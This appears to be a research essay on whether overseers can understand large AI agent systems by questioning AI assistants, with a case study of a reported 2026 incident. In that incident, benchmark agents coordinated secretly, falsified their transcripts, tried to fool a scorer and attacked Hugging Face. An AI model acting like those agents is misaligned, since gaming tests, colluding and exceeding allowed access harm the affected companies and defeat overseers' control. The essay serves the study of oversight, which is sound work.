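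1. What standard of understanding do people have to meet? An owner may be satisfied with knowing that the agents are making money, while an overseer may need to predict what they would do if their instructions changed.
2. Can people think of the questions that matter, or recognise them when an assistant suggests them?
3. Do the records contain the answers, including what passed between agents and why they acted?
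4. How often are an honest assistant's answers wrong or misleading, and do several assistants tend to make the same mistakes?
5. Can people check enough of the answers to know when to trust the rest, without spending so much time that they fall behind?
6. Do warnings reach someone with the power to act, early enough and seldom enough that the person takes them seriously?

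## What it means to understand a very large system

The two sides often use different standards for understanding. Davidson's business owner can know almost nothing about the AIs' work. Davenport wants people to keep track of all of it, and Steinhardt would test them with probing questions. So two people could agree on how well an analysis assistant works and still disagree about whether its users understand anything.

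### Facts, connections and trust

Suppose an assistant tells an overseer that 91 of 1,300 agents reported passing tests they never ran. It adds that 130 agents worked on machines without a software package they needed, and that lead agents accept only "pass" or "fail" as a status. The overseer could collect thousands of such facts and still not know why the false reports occur.

Philosophers usually reserve the word "understanding" for a grasp of how facts depend on one another, or "how things hang together", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words. Many regard this as a distinctive kind of knowledge, according to Lynch's *Understanding and Coming to Understand*. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping how the information about it fits together, which lets a person reason from one piece to another and act on the result. Catherine Elgin adds that people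 come to understand when they fit new information into a system of thought that they have to revise to accommodate it. In this sense, the overseer has understood the two permitted statuses once knowing them changes what the overseer expects of an agent that can't run its tests.

*The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) draws on two other philosophers to list what people who understand something can typically do: predict, investigate further, classify new cases and explain it to others. Philosophers disagree about whether such abilities are part of understanding or result from it, but the disagreement doesn't matter for testing an overseer.

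People who lack this grasp can still have good reason to trust someone who has it. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson who has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's training and inquiry, so they add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig argues that it can still be rational for the layperson to believe the claim, even if they could never carry out or follow the inquiry.

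Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Its teams spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 on collecting data, then examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Nobody could have done this alone, and many of its authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained.

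However, Hardwig requires a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. When an assistant builds a report from summaries of summaries, the model that first summarised a transcript may be the only reader it has had. Hardwig also thinks that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious frauds and incompetents. Physicists can expose a biased colleague too, because they can test each other's arguments. An overseer's trust in an assistant is much better founded if somebody, such as an engineer who regularly reads the transcripts, can test the assistant's work in this way.

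### Systems that people can understand in parts

Nobody can keep every dependency among 1,300 agents in mind. How strongly the parts of the system affect one another determines whether anybody needs to. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and is affected by them only in aggregate in the long run.

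Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and each room contains cubicles with thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, then several hours later the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. Several days later, the whole building has almost the same temperature. In the usual equation for heat flow, the temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at the rate

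dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ is how readily heat flows between cubicles i and j. In a table of these coefficients that lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε.

Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. The heat-exchange coefficient is 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 per hour between cubicles in different rooms. A temperature difference within a room halves about every 20 minutes, while the difference between the rooms' averages halves about every 17 hours. By the end of a morning, the cubicles in each room are at nearly the same temperature, so an observer needs only one thermometer per room.

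Simon thought structures like this greatly help people understand complex systems. Someone who studies relations between two nations, for example, doesn't have to follow how each citizen of one deals with each citizen of the other. He suggested that any important complex systems without such a structure may largely escape human understanding, because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than people can manage.

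An agent system could meet Simon's condition. Suppose the 1,300 agents form 130 teams of ten. Each team repairs a different shop's website, with its own copy of the code and its own test machines, and the teams share only a computing budget. Of the 844,350 possible pairs of agents, 5,850 are on the same team. An overseer can study one team closely and needs to know only how much of the budget the others use. If every agent runs on the same model, much of what the overseer learns about one team will also apply to the rest. Simon counted this sort of repetition, in which a few kinds of parts recur in many arrangements, as one reason a complex system can have a short description.

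Suppose the teams also share a file of tips, which every agent reads before starting work and can add to. An agent working on a bakery's shop writes that tests can be counted as passed if they need a missing package. Within an hour, agents in forty other teams are following the tip. An overseer who studies one of those teams will see that it counted such tests as passed, but will find no reason for this in the team's work. Separate reports on each team would make the forty lapses look unrelated. Human organisations have some protection against such rapid spread because, as Simon pointed out, a person can hold only one conversation at a time. A memo can reach thousands of employees, but few of them can rewrite it, and they don't all act on it within the hour.

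The system can still be understandable despite the shared file. Simon noted a similar exception in economics, where most goods depend closely on only a few others but consumption has strong links to almost everything, so economists have to give it a special place in their analysis. An overseer could likewise give the file special attention by reading it every day. Or they could have someone approve each new tip, which would weaken the links between teams but slow the teams down. Understanding the system gets much harder if agents also directly message agents on other teams.

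In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers called the idea of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He argued that links cutting across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict. The bakery tip, for example, was one line in a file, and it changed the work of forty teams. To find out whether teams are separate, an overseer would do better to cut a link between them and see what changes than to count the messages that pass along it.

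### Why people feel they understand when they don't

People overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For each of four items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding of these items again, they gave lower ratings.

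People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which researchers call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Others have since found the illusion in children and in experts. This is a problem for overseers, because they need to understand mechanisms to explain why an agent system behaves as it does.

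People may feel they understand a device partly because they confuse knowing how to use it with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works while trying to pair a phone with it. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. An overseer who can easily start, pause and question agents may make the same confusion and feel they understand the agents.

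Nguyen's paper explains that people treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and a sense of clarity as a signal to stop, because nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly. But it is easy to make an inaccurate claim feel clear. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or in a more legible font. They also enjoy seeing scattered facts fall into place and then being able to explain new ones easily, and conspiracy theories offer both pleasures.

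Official metrics can do this too, even if nobody means to mislead. At a university where Nguyen worked, students' scores on multiple-choice tests fed automatically into measures of how well a class, then a department, then the whole university taught critical thinking. Each step was explicit and easy to explain to a colleague, but a high score is an imperfect sign of a good education. Nguyen thinks it plausible that a sense of clarity leads people to stop inquiring, but says the hypothesis needs more empirical work. If he's right, an overseer who reads a tidy report sorting 1,300 transcripts into eight named failures could stop investigating too early, even if the assistant sincerely wanted to help.

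Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply similar concerns to scientists who use AI. They cite experiments in which people claimed to understand a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it, even though no one had explained it to them. In other experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook what they could look up for what they knew. Students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett add that researchers may assume the only hypotheses worth testing are those that AI tools can test. An overseer could likewise believe that the only questions worth asking are those an assistant answers well.

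These findings make it likely that people who question an assistant will overestimate how well they understand an agent system. They don't show that these people understand less than they would without the assistant. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of overseers the same transcripts and the same amount of time, but giving only one group an assistant. The overseers would rate their own understanding of the system and then take a test on it. The group with the assistant might be more overconfident and still score higher.

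### Four abilities to test

A person can make a correct prediction and still explain it wrongly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how Isaac Newton worked out which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. His calculation and answer were right, but the reason he gave in words was wrong and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. The paper concludes that most scientists believe they understand more than they do.

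Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists who regard theirs as provisional and try to refute them can discover where they fall short. One of the tools he recommends is preregistration, in which researchers commit to their predictions and methods before they see the results. Overseers could do something similar. Four abilities that depend on understanding are fairly easy to test:

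1. **Predicting the effect of a change.** The overseer writes down what will happen if, say, more test machines lose a package. Somebody then makes the change in a copy of the system.
2. **Noticing what is out of place.** Somebody alters a few runs, for example so that an agent opens customer records it has no use for. The overseer has to spot the problem without knowing what to look for.
3. **Saying where to intervene.** The overseer names the one change that would most reduce a problem, and a trial shows how much it helps.
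4. **Detecting a false account.** The overseer reads pairs of explanations of the same events, in which one explanation is correct and the other gives a plausible but wrong cause. Someone who guessed would pick the correct one in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time.

Overseers should have an assistant during these tests, because they would have one at work. But the assistant should give some of the false accounts in the fourth test, under secret instructions to defend a wrong cause. Otherwise the overseer could ask it which account is true, and the test would measure only the assistant.

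Of the 130 agents without a package, 91 (70%) reported passing tests they never ran. The overseer asks the assistant why. The assistant is honest but has read only the agents' final messages, and it answers incorrectly that the agents overlook the missing package. The agents do notice it, but lead agents accept only "pass" or "fail", so they can't report that a test didn't run, and most choose "pass". The overseer has known about the two statuses from the start but has never connected them with the false reports.

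In the prediction test, somebody removes the package from another 130 machines. The overseer expects 70% of the 260 affected agents to overlook the problem, and predicts 182 false reports. The trial produces 179, an excellent result. The overseer then reads both explanations and picks the wrong one, because it has just led to an accurate prediction. But the correct explanation would have led to the same prediction, so the trial gave no reason to prefer either. Other changes would have separated them:

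| Change | If agents overlook the missing package | If agents can't report it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the package from more machines | More false reports | More false reports |
| Display a prominent warning about the package | Far fewer false reports | About as many |
| Allow the status "not run" | About as many | Far fewer false reports |

The overseer would probably add the warning, and so fail the intervention test too. A good prediction test therefore has to include changes for which rival explanations lead to different predictions. Reading a few transcripts in full might also have exposed the mistake, if the agents had mentioned the missing package in their reasoning. A dishonest assistant would be harder to catch, because it could choose a false explanation that fits the results of every change the overseer is likely to try.

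### Managers and ministers

Few people at the top of large organisations could pass these tests. A health minister probably can't say which change to a hospital's rota would shorten its waiting lists, and might well believe a plausible but false account of why they had grown. Yet most people would say that a competent minister can run a health service. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that public decision-makers can't avoid depending on experts, and that demanding they master every complex field themselves is no solution. Hardwig thinks that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, points out that science succeeds even though scientists' explanations may have many of the same gaps as laypeople's, and credits this to the ways scientists learn to use what others understand.

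This is a good objection to requiring one person to pass all four tests for a whole system, but a much weaker one to requiring that somebody pass them for each part. The minister depends on nurses, managers and statisticians who know their own hospitals and can recognise a false report about them. Hardwig suggests that in cases like the physics paper, the community may know the result although no single member does. A company could build such a community by assigning ten of its 130 agent teams to each of 13 engineers and testing each engineer on those ten. If the system is nearly decomposable, the engineers together would understand most of what it does. But with the shared file of tips, all 13 might pass while nobody understood how a bad habit had spread through the file from the bakery to forty other shops. If the company employs no such engineers, the assistant may be the only one who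 could tell the overseer that a report is false.

Ministers can leave most predictions and remedies to other people, but they must still choose between advisers who disagree. Hardwig thinks that when the best experts are divided, a layperson has to suspend judgement or choose on a non-rational basis, though a layperson can sometimes reject an expert for bias or bad faith. Willard warns that deferring to authorities tends to cut debate short. But someone with access to an agent system's records can ask the defenders of each account for a passage that the other account can't explain. In the missing-package case, one line in which an agent mentions the package would be enough to reject the claim that every agent had overlooked it.

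## The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, three people had six days to work out what more than a thousand AI agents had done over most of a week, and AI assistants did most of the reading for them. Their investigation is the most direct test so far of whether people can understand a large agent system by asking AI assistants about it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they did it and much that went wrong. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed giving everyone a loyal AI representative, is chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research.

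### What the agents did

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden text, the "flag". The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and some 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

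Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified.

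### The terms OpenAI set

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Three questions that METR had earlier recommended for such investigations were out of scope: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

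OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing choices.

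Some readers objected online that such work should not be called independent when the company sets the scope, edits the text and decides whom to invite next time. A few wanted laws that would force companies to give investigators access. The objection to calling the work independent is strongest for the subjects the investigators could not examine, and weaker for their account of their own methods, in which they voluntarily reported errors that no outsider could have found.

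OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model, so the investigators could not change something in an agent's surroundings and run the agent again, as Meng and colleagues did with the leaked hacking answer. This weakened their explanations of why the agents acted as they did, which rest entirely on what the agents wrote and did at the time.

### How the picture changed with the data

The investigators visited OpenAI three times because the records they had at first were not good enough.

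| Visit | Transcripts | Tokens the assistants could process per minute | What was still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | 40 million | How OpenAI had chosen the data and what was missing |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | How sophisticated the agents' coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | Whether subtler falsifications had escaped notice |

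On the first visit, the investigators began with a selection of transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received the full set of 1.2 million entries late on the last day. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had cut up to post them. The investigators used pattern-matching rules, largely written by AI, to sort the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. They put the total at over 70,000 after allowing for entries the rules could not classify. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

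On the second visit, they estimated how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an assistant search the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the assistant found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found the writers of six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Adjusted for writers the search had overlooked, this result meant that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

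OpenAI had assembled that set by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This was a sensible way to find incriminating transcripts, but it missed some. Drill-down could not have revealed the gap. The investigators discovered it only because they could check the transcripts against the board, which was a separate record of the same events.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the main board's address, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, an assistant traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, found a likely source for six more, and found no source for the last one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it.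 Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' machines were reset, and some transcripts seem to have ended early.

These figures are good, but a sample of 100 leaves them uncertain by a few percentage points either way, and it tests coverage of only one board. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package store, but the investigators did not check that estimate carefully. Agents also passed files through outside services.

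More complete data changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened, as well as their figures. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept recurring on the board, was an agent's name. They had thought it referred to a stage of a joint project. The agent that most often used the name was a chief organiser, which sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that came from it, directly or through others. Anyone who mistook this agent for a project stage would have struggled to say where to intervene. The investigators also learned only on the third visit that parts of the transcripts they were reading had been falsified by agents.

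### Twelve questions put to every transcript

The assistants were GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large nested teams of further agents. Their main tool was the sweep, and the investigators ran twelve over the full set of transcripts to find out, for example, whether an agent had joined the attack, communicated outside the main board, helped other agents at no benefit to itself, or tried to deceive or warn people. Sol read each transcript in stretches short enough to process at once, and for each stretch it listed the most relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another assistant then read the top-rated examples and a random selection of others, looked up the surrounding passages, and wrote a report.

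The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps. Another found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

A finding that something almost never happened depends heavily on how many of the real cases the sweep catches. Dubois and colleagues tested their sweep for refusals against 400 hand-labelled transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues describe no such test for theirs. Their sweep for falsified transcripts found 96, which is the source of the 7% figure, but they know it missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that had founded the message board. The measured share of agents that showed an interest in tampering with their records also depended on how strictly the model interpreted the question. The final sweep gave 20% or more, while earlier, looser versions, which also counted some other kinds of cheating, gave about 50%.

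Asking overlapping questions made up for some of the misses. The sweep for deleted messages found a communication channel that the sweep for communication had missed. The investigators found the falsified entries when they followed up an earlier sweep about deception, whose results had not included them. An overseer who asked each question once and took each answer as complete would have missed both.

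The assistants did best where somebody could check their answers against known facts. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so nobody could put events from different agents in order. An assistant wrote a program that found places where the time happened to appear in a transcript and estimated the times in between. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes. Estimates for stretches with few known times are probably less accurate than these results suggest.

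The slow step was now reading the assistants' analysis. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, the limit of 400 million tokens a minute would have let the assistants read all 1,300 in under seven minutes, compared with 65 working years for a person. But the assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take one person more than 40 hours to read at two and a half minutes a page. The pages were often hard to understand and did not put the most important findings first. The investigators had no time to take in much of the final analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, those on large joint projects, on team structures and on evading security checks, and they read a fourth only quickly.

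### What the assistants got wrong

One assistant left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators asked a third to look for anything interesting. It made many claims that did not hold up, but it also found real cases of agents in conflict with one another.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The assistant that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent was being malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second assistant to review the episode, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent had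 approval from "the board". The board was the message board, so the approval came from the other attackers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had agreed to it.

The investigators caught this error because they went back to it. They tried to check as much as they could by hand, but the messages were compressed and full of private abbreviations, and passages of reasoning made little sense without reading much of what came before. They could not read deeply enough to confirm some of the episodes they published. Wijk and colleagues write that they had to defer to the assistants "to a substantial extent" and expect other errors remain. They particularly worry that the episodes the assistants picked out make the agents look more honest, or better coordinated, than they were.

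The errors did not surprise METR, whose *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had found that agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human experts. Better instructions to the assistants helped somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

### Which errors an honest assistant would also make

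The investigators did not catch an assistant lying. Most of the failures they found could easily come from one that was trying to help.

| Failure | Would an honest assistant also commit it? |
|---|---|
| Leaving data out of a figure | Yes, since it takes only a slip in the analysis |
| Inventing differences between two datasets | Yes, since models asked for a comparison tend to supply a difference |
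| Missing falsified entries | Yes, since the evidence was complicated and some of it was missing |
| Burying the main findings in long reports | Yes, since selecting what matters takes good judgement |
| Adopting the studied agent's point of view | Quite possibly |
| Deliberately giving a misleading account | No |

The approving message board is the hardest case to classify. An honest assistant may start describing events as one party does after reading a very long record written entirely by that party, but an assistant inclined to protect other AIs would produce much the same text. One way to distinguish these two explanations would be to rewrite the record so that the attacker is human and see whether the assistant describes events more harshly.

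The investigators had little protection against an assistant that set out to mislead them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Its agents had cooperated at length in activity they knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made Sol more likely to side with them. Wijk and colleagues say they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. Critics online thought relying on such a model was unacceptable if there was a serious chance that AIs were scheming together. The list of known failures does not show how large that chance was, because careless mistakes are much easier to discover than competent lies. Honest errors would make up most of the list even if there had also been lies.

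Several of the worst problems would have arisen even if the assistants had been perfectly honest and had perfect judgement. The 285 transcripts were missing 70% of the activity, and three people did not have time to study twelve sets of findings, though shorter and better-organised reports would have helped them.

### Whether people could have done it alone

Despite these complaints, Wijk and colleagues write that without AI a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Albergotti estimates that the transcripts are as long as about 10,000 novels. Three people reading for six days could have read parts of a few dozen agents' transcripts, and would probably have learned that the agents shared a message board and were trying to cheat. It is hard to see how they could have counted the attackers, traced messages to their writers or identified the main organiser.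 The $400,000 in credits came to about $300 per transcript, far less than anyone would charge to read one.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that there are no good approaches yet for understanding what AI "swarms" are doing and what they are aiming at. He half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI, and noted that the assistants were about as capable as the agents they were studying. Albergotti goes further and concludes that using AI to counter rogue AI had a real-world test and "came up short". That is too harsh a verdict on using AI to understand what agents did. The investigators produced a detailed account of the attack, mostly traceable to the records, and were candid about its gaps. But they are specialists who worked under unusual conditions, with free credits, help from nine OpenAI researchers and two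 return visits. They were also explaining an attack that had ended more than two weeks before they started.

The investigators also needed assistants whose safety filters would not block the work. OpenAI's filters at first interfered with the analysis because the records were full of hacking, and the company had to provide a version of Sol without the filters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the filters on commercial models blocked the processing of its logs because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days this would normally have taken.

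### Three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators all used AI to help reconstruct the attack or respond to it, or drew on analysis that did, but their accounts differ. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into some 6,280 clusters. Its summary, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the attacker throughout as a single "agent". Hugging Face had logs from its own platform and others it recovered from an outside machine the attackers had taken over. These logs showed commands in great detail, but the company did not have OpenAI's transcripts of some 700 separate agents. As a result, a careful analysis of the available records still gave a badly wrong idea of who was attacking.

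OpenAI's report covers a longer period than the outside one. It describes a note that an agent left in the package store on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file, a security alert on 27 June, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The two reports agree on the main points but are not fully independent. OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its analysis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

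The accounts also disagree about motive. Hugging Face said it inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test solutions. OpenAI likewise writes that agents thought Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly wanted to know how the scorer worked. The only customer content Hugging Face found the attackers had opened was five datasets connected with the benchmark. An agent with either aim would look for such datasets, so the actions alone don't show which explanation is right.

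The agents' reasoning and messages suggest that they were looking for the scorer, to find out how their work would be judged, rather than for the solutions. By the time of the attack they already knew how to produce the flags, and many were convinced that their task had no legitimate solution. Moving the solutions somewhere safer would do little to stop agents with that goal from trying again, but removing the impossible tasks from the benchmark would take away much of their reason to cheat.

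## Whether people know what to ask

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack started with seven agreed questions and a known break-in. An overseer on an ordinary day has neither. To ask how often agents falsely report passing tests, the overseer must already suspect that some of them do. An assistant that answers every question truthfully and completely may still not reveal a problem nobody suspects, unless it also volunteers information that people didn't ask for.

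### How a worry becomes a question

Librarians have long dealt with people who can't say what they need. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Robert Taylor interviewed librarians and information specialists about how they find out what a visitor wants. He described four stages in how a question develops. It begins as a vague dissatisfaction, which the person may not be conscious of. It then becomes a rambling description of an area of doubt, and then a clear statement of what the person wants to know. Finally, the person adapts that statement to what they think the files can provide.

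An overseer might start with a feeling that the agents finish their work too quickly. This becomes a suspicion that something is wrong with the testing, and then a clear question about whether agents run the tests they report on. But the overseer may type only a request to count the transcripts that contain the word "skipped".

Taylor found that people tend to open with this last, reduced version of their question unless they know the librarian well. A skilled librarian works backwards from it by asking people why they want to know and what sort of answer they would accept. Steinhardt wants oversight assistants to have the same kind of conversation, which they could do at any hour. Taylor's account is based on interviews, though, and he noted that nobody had measured how well such conversations work.

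*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) explains why people find it hard to specify what they need. People search because they have recognised a gap or inconsistency in what they know, which Belkin calls an "anomalous state of knowledge", but the same gap prevents them from saying what would fill it. Because people write documents about what they know and queries about what they don't, the document that most resembles a query may not be the useful one. The paper proposes asking people to describe their problem instead. Belkin and colleagues interviewed 35 people and judged that ordinary matching would suit only two of them.

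This is good advice for an overseer. An assistant has more to work with if the overseer says that the company is about to let agents change its website without review, and asks what might go wrong, than if the overseer asks for a count. But in Belkin's account, the person has already recognised an anomaly. If every report looks normal, the overseer hasn't recognised one and so has no problem to describe.

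### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

People can also miss most of the answer to a question they have thought of. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. Their database held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searches until they were satisfied that they had more than 75% of the relevant documents, having said they needed at least 75% to defend the case.

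Blair and Maron then looked for what 40 of the searches had missed. They took random samples from parts of the database where they expected to find more relevant documents, and the lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that these weren't search results. On average, the searches had found only 20% of the relevant documents. This figure is an upper limit, because it leaves out any relevant documents in the parts that Blair and Maron didn't sample.

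The searches failed mainly because nobody could predict the words other people had used. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident. People who criticised it in writing called it an accident, but those involved, and perhaps to blame, called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They spent more than 40 hours following one device through five different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

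The size of the database made this worse. Many single-word searches returned more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals added words to shorten the list. A search finds a document only if the searcher thinks of a word and the document contains it. If each has a 70% chance and the two are independent, a search for one word finds 49% of the relevant documents. A search that requires five such words finds 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%.

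The lawyers didn't notice that documents were missing because they saw only what the searches had found. About 79% of those documents were relevant, so the results looked good. The lawyers couldn't remember everything in 350,000 pages, but they recognised important documents when they saw them. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again, their judgements were almost perfectly consistent. Using paralegals doesn't seem to have been the main problem either. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, they found 15% of the relevant documents on average, compared with the paralegals' 11%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

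Language models have largely solved the problem of wording. A model that reads "unfortunate situation" in context can usually tell that it refers to the accident, just as the UK AI Security Institute's model recognised refusals that a keyword search had missed. Assistants could also read the lawyers' whole database, about 100 million tokens, in 15 seconds at the highest rate available to the Hugging Face investigators. An overseer with a good question is therefore much better off than those lawyers were.

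An overseer can still make the lawyers' mistake of judging a search only by what it found. If a report lists 37 runs with false claims about tests, and all 37 really contain them, the report looks excellent whether the total number of such runs is 40 or 200. Agents also write most of the text in their own transcripts, and an agent that has cut a corner may describe it in terms as mild as those used by the people involved in the accident.

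### Reading a sample of what the search rejected

Law firms later adopted a method called technology-assisted review, which a US federal judge approved in 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from these decisions to rank the rest. The lawyers read the highest-ranked documents and set the others aside. They can then check the result by reading a random sample of those set aside.

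Suppose reviewers have found 900 relevant documents and set aside 30,000 as irrelevant. They read 1,500 of the 30,000 at random and find that 15 are relevant. That is 1%, so the 30,000 probably include about 300 relevant documents, and the review has found 900 of about 1,200, or about 75%. The lawyers in the 1985 study had only their impression of how much they had found.

An overseer can check a sample of the transcripts that a sweep didn't flag, although finding rare behaviour requires a large sample. This shows how complete the sweep's answer is, but it may not reveal that the overseer asked the wrong question. For example, someone who checks 1,500 documents for mentions of an accident might come across a fraud, but they aren't looking for one.

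A lawsuit also brings in an opponent who can demand documents and has every reason to ask about whatever the company would prefer not to discuss. An overseer who works for the company may have no opponent to raise those questions.

### Ten analysts and a lost rocket

Intelligence analysts face a problem closer to the overseer's. They have to notice threats nobody has asked about, in more reports than they can read. *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) describes an analyst who had 24 hours to report everything known about the command structures of a country nobody had been monitoring. His search returned 42,000 documents, and he could scan about 15,000 in a day.

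They gave a similar task to ten professional analysts with 7 to 30 years of experience. Each had three to four hours to explain why the first Ariane 5 rocket had exploded in June 1996 and what the immediate effects were. It had exploded because software reused from a slower rocket couldn't handle the Ariane 5's horizontal speed. The analysts could search about 2,000 reports, including nine that the researchers considered especially informative. The results cover eight analysts, because one studied the wrong accident and another wouldn't finish without a printer.

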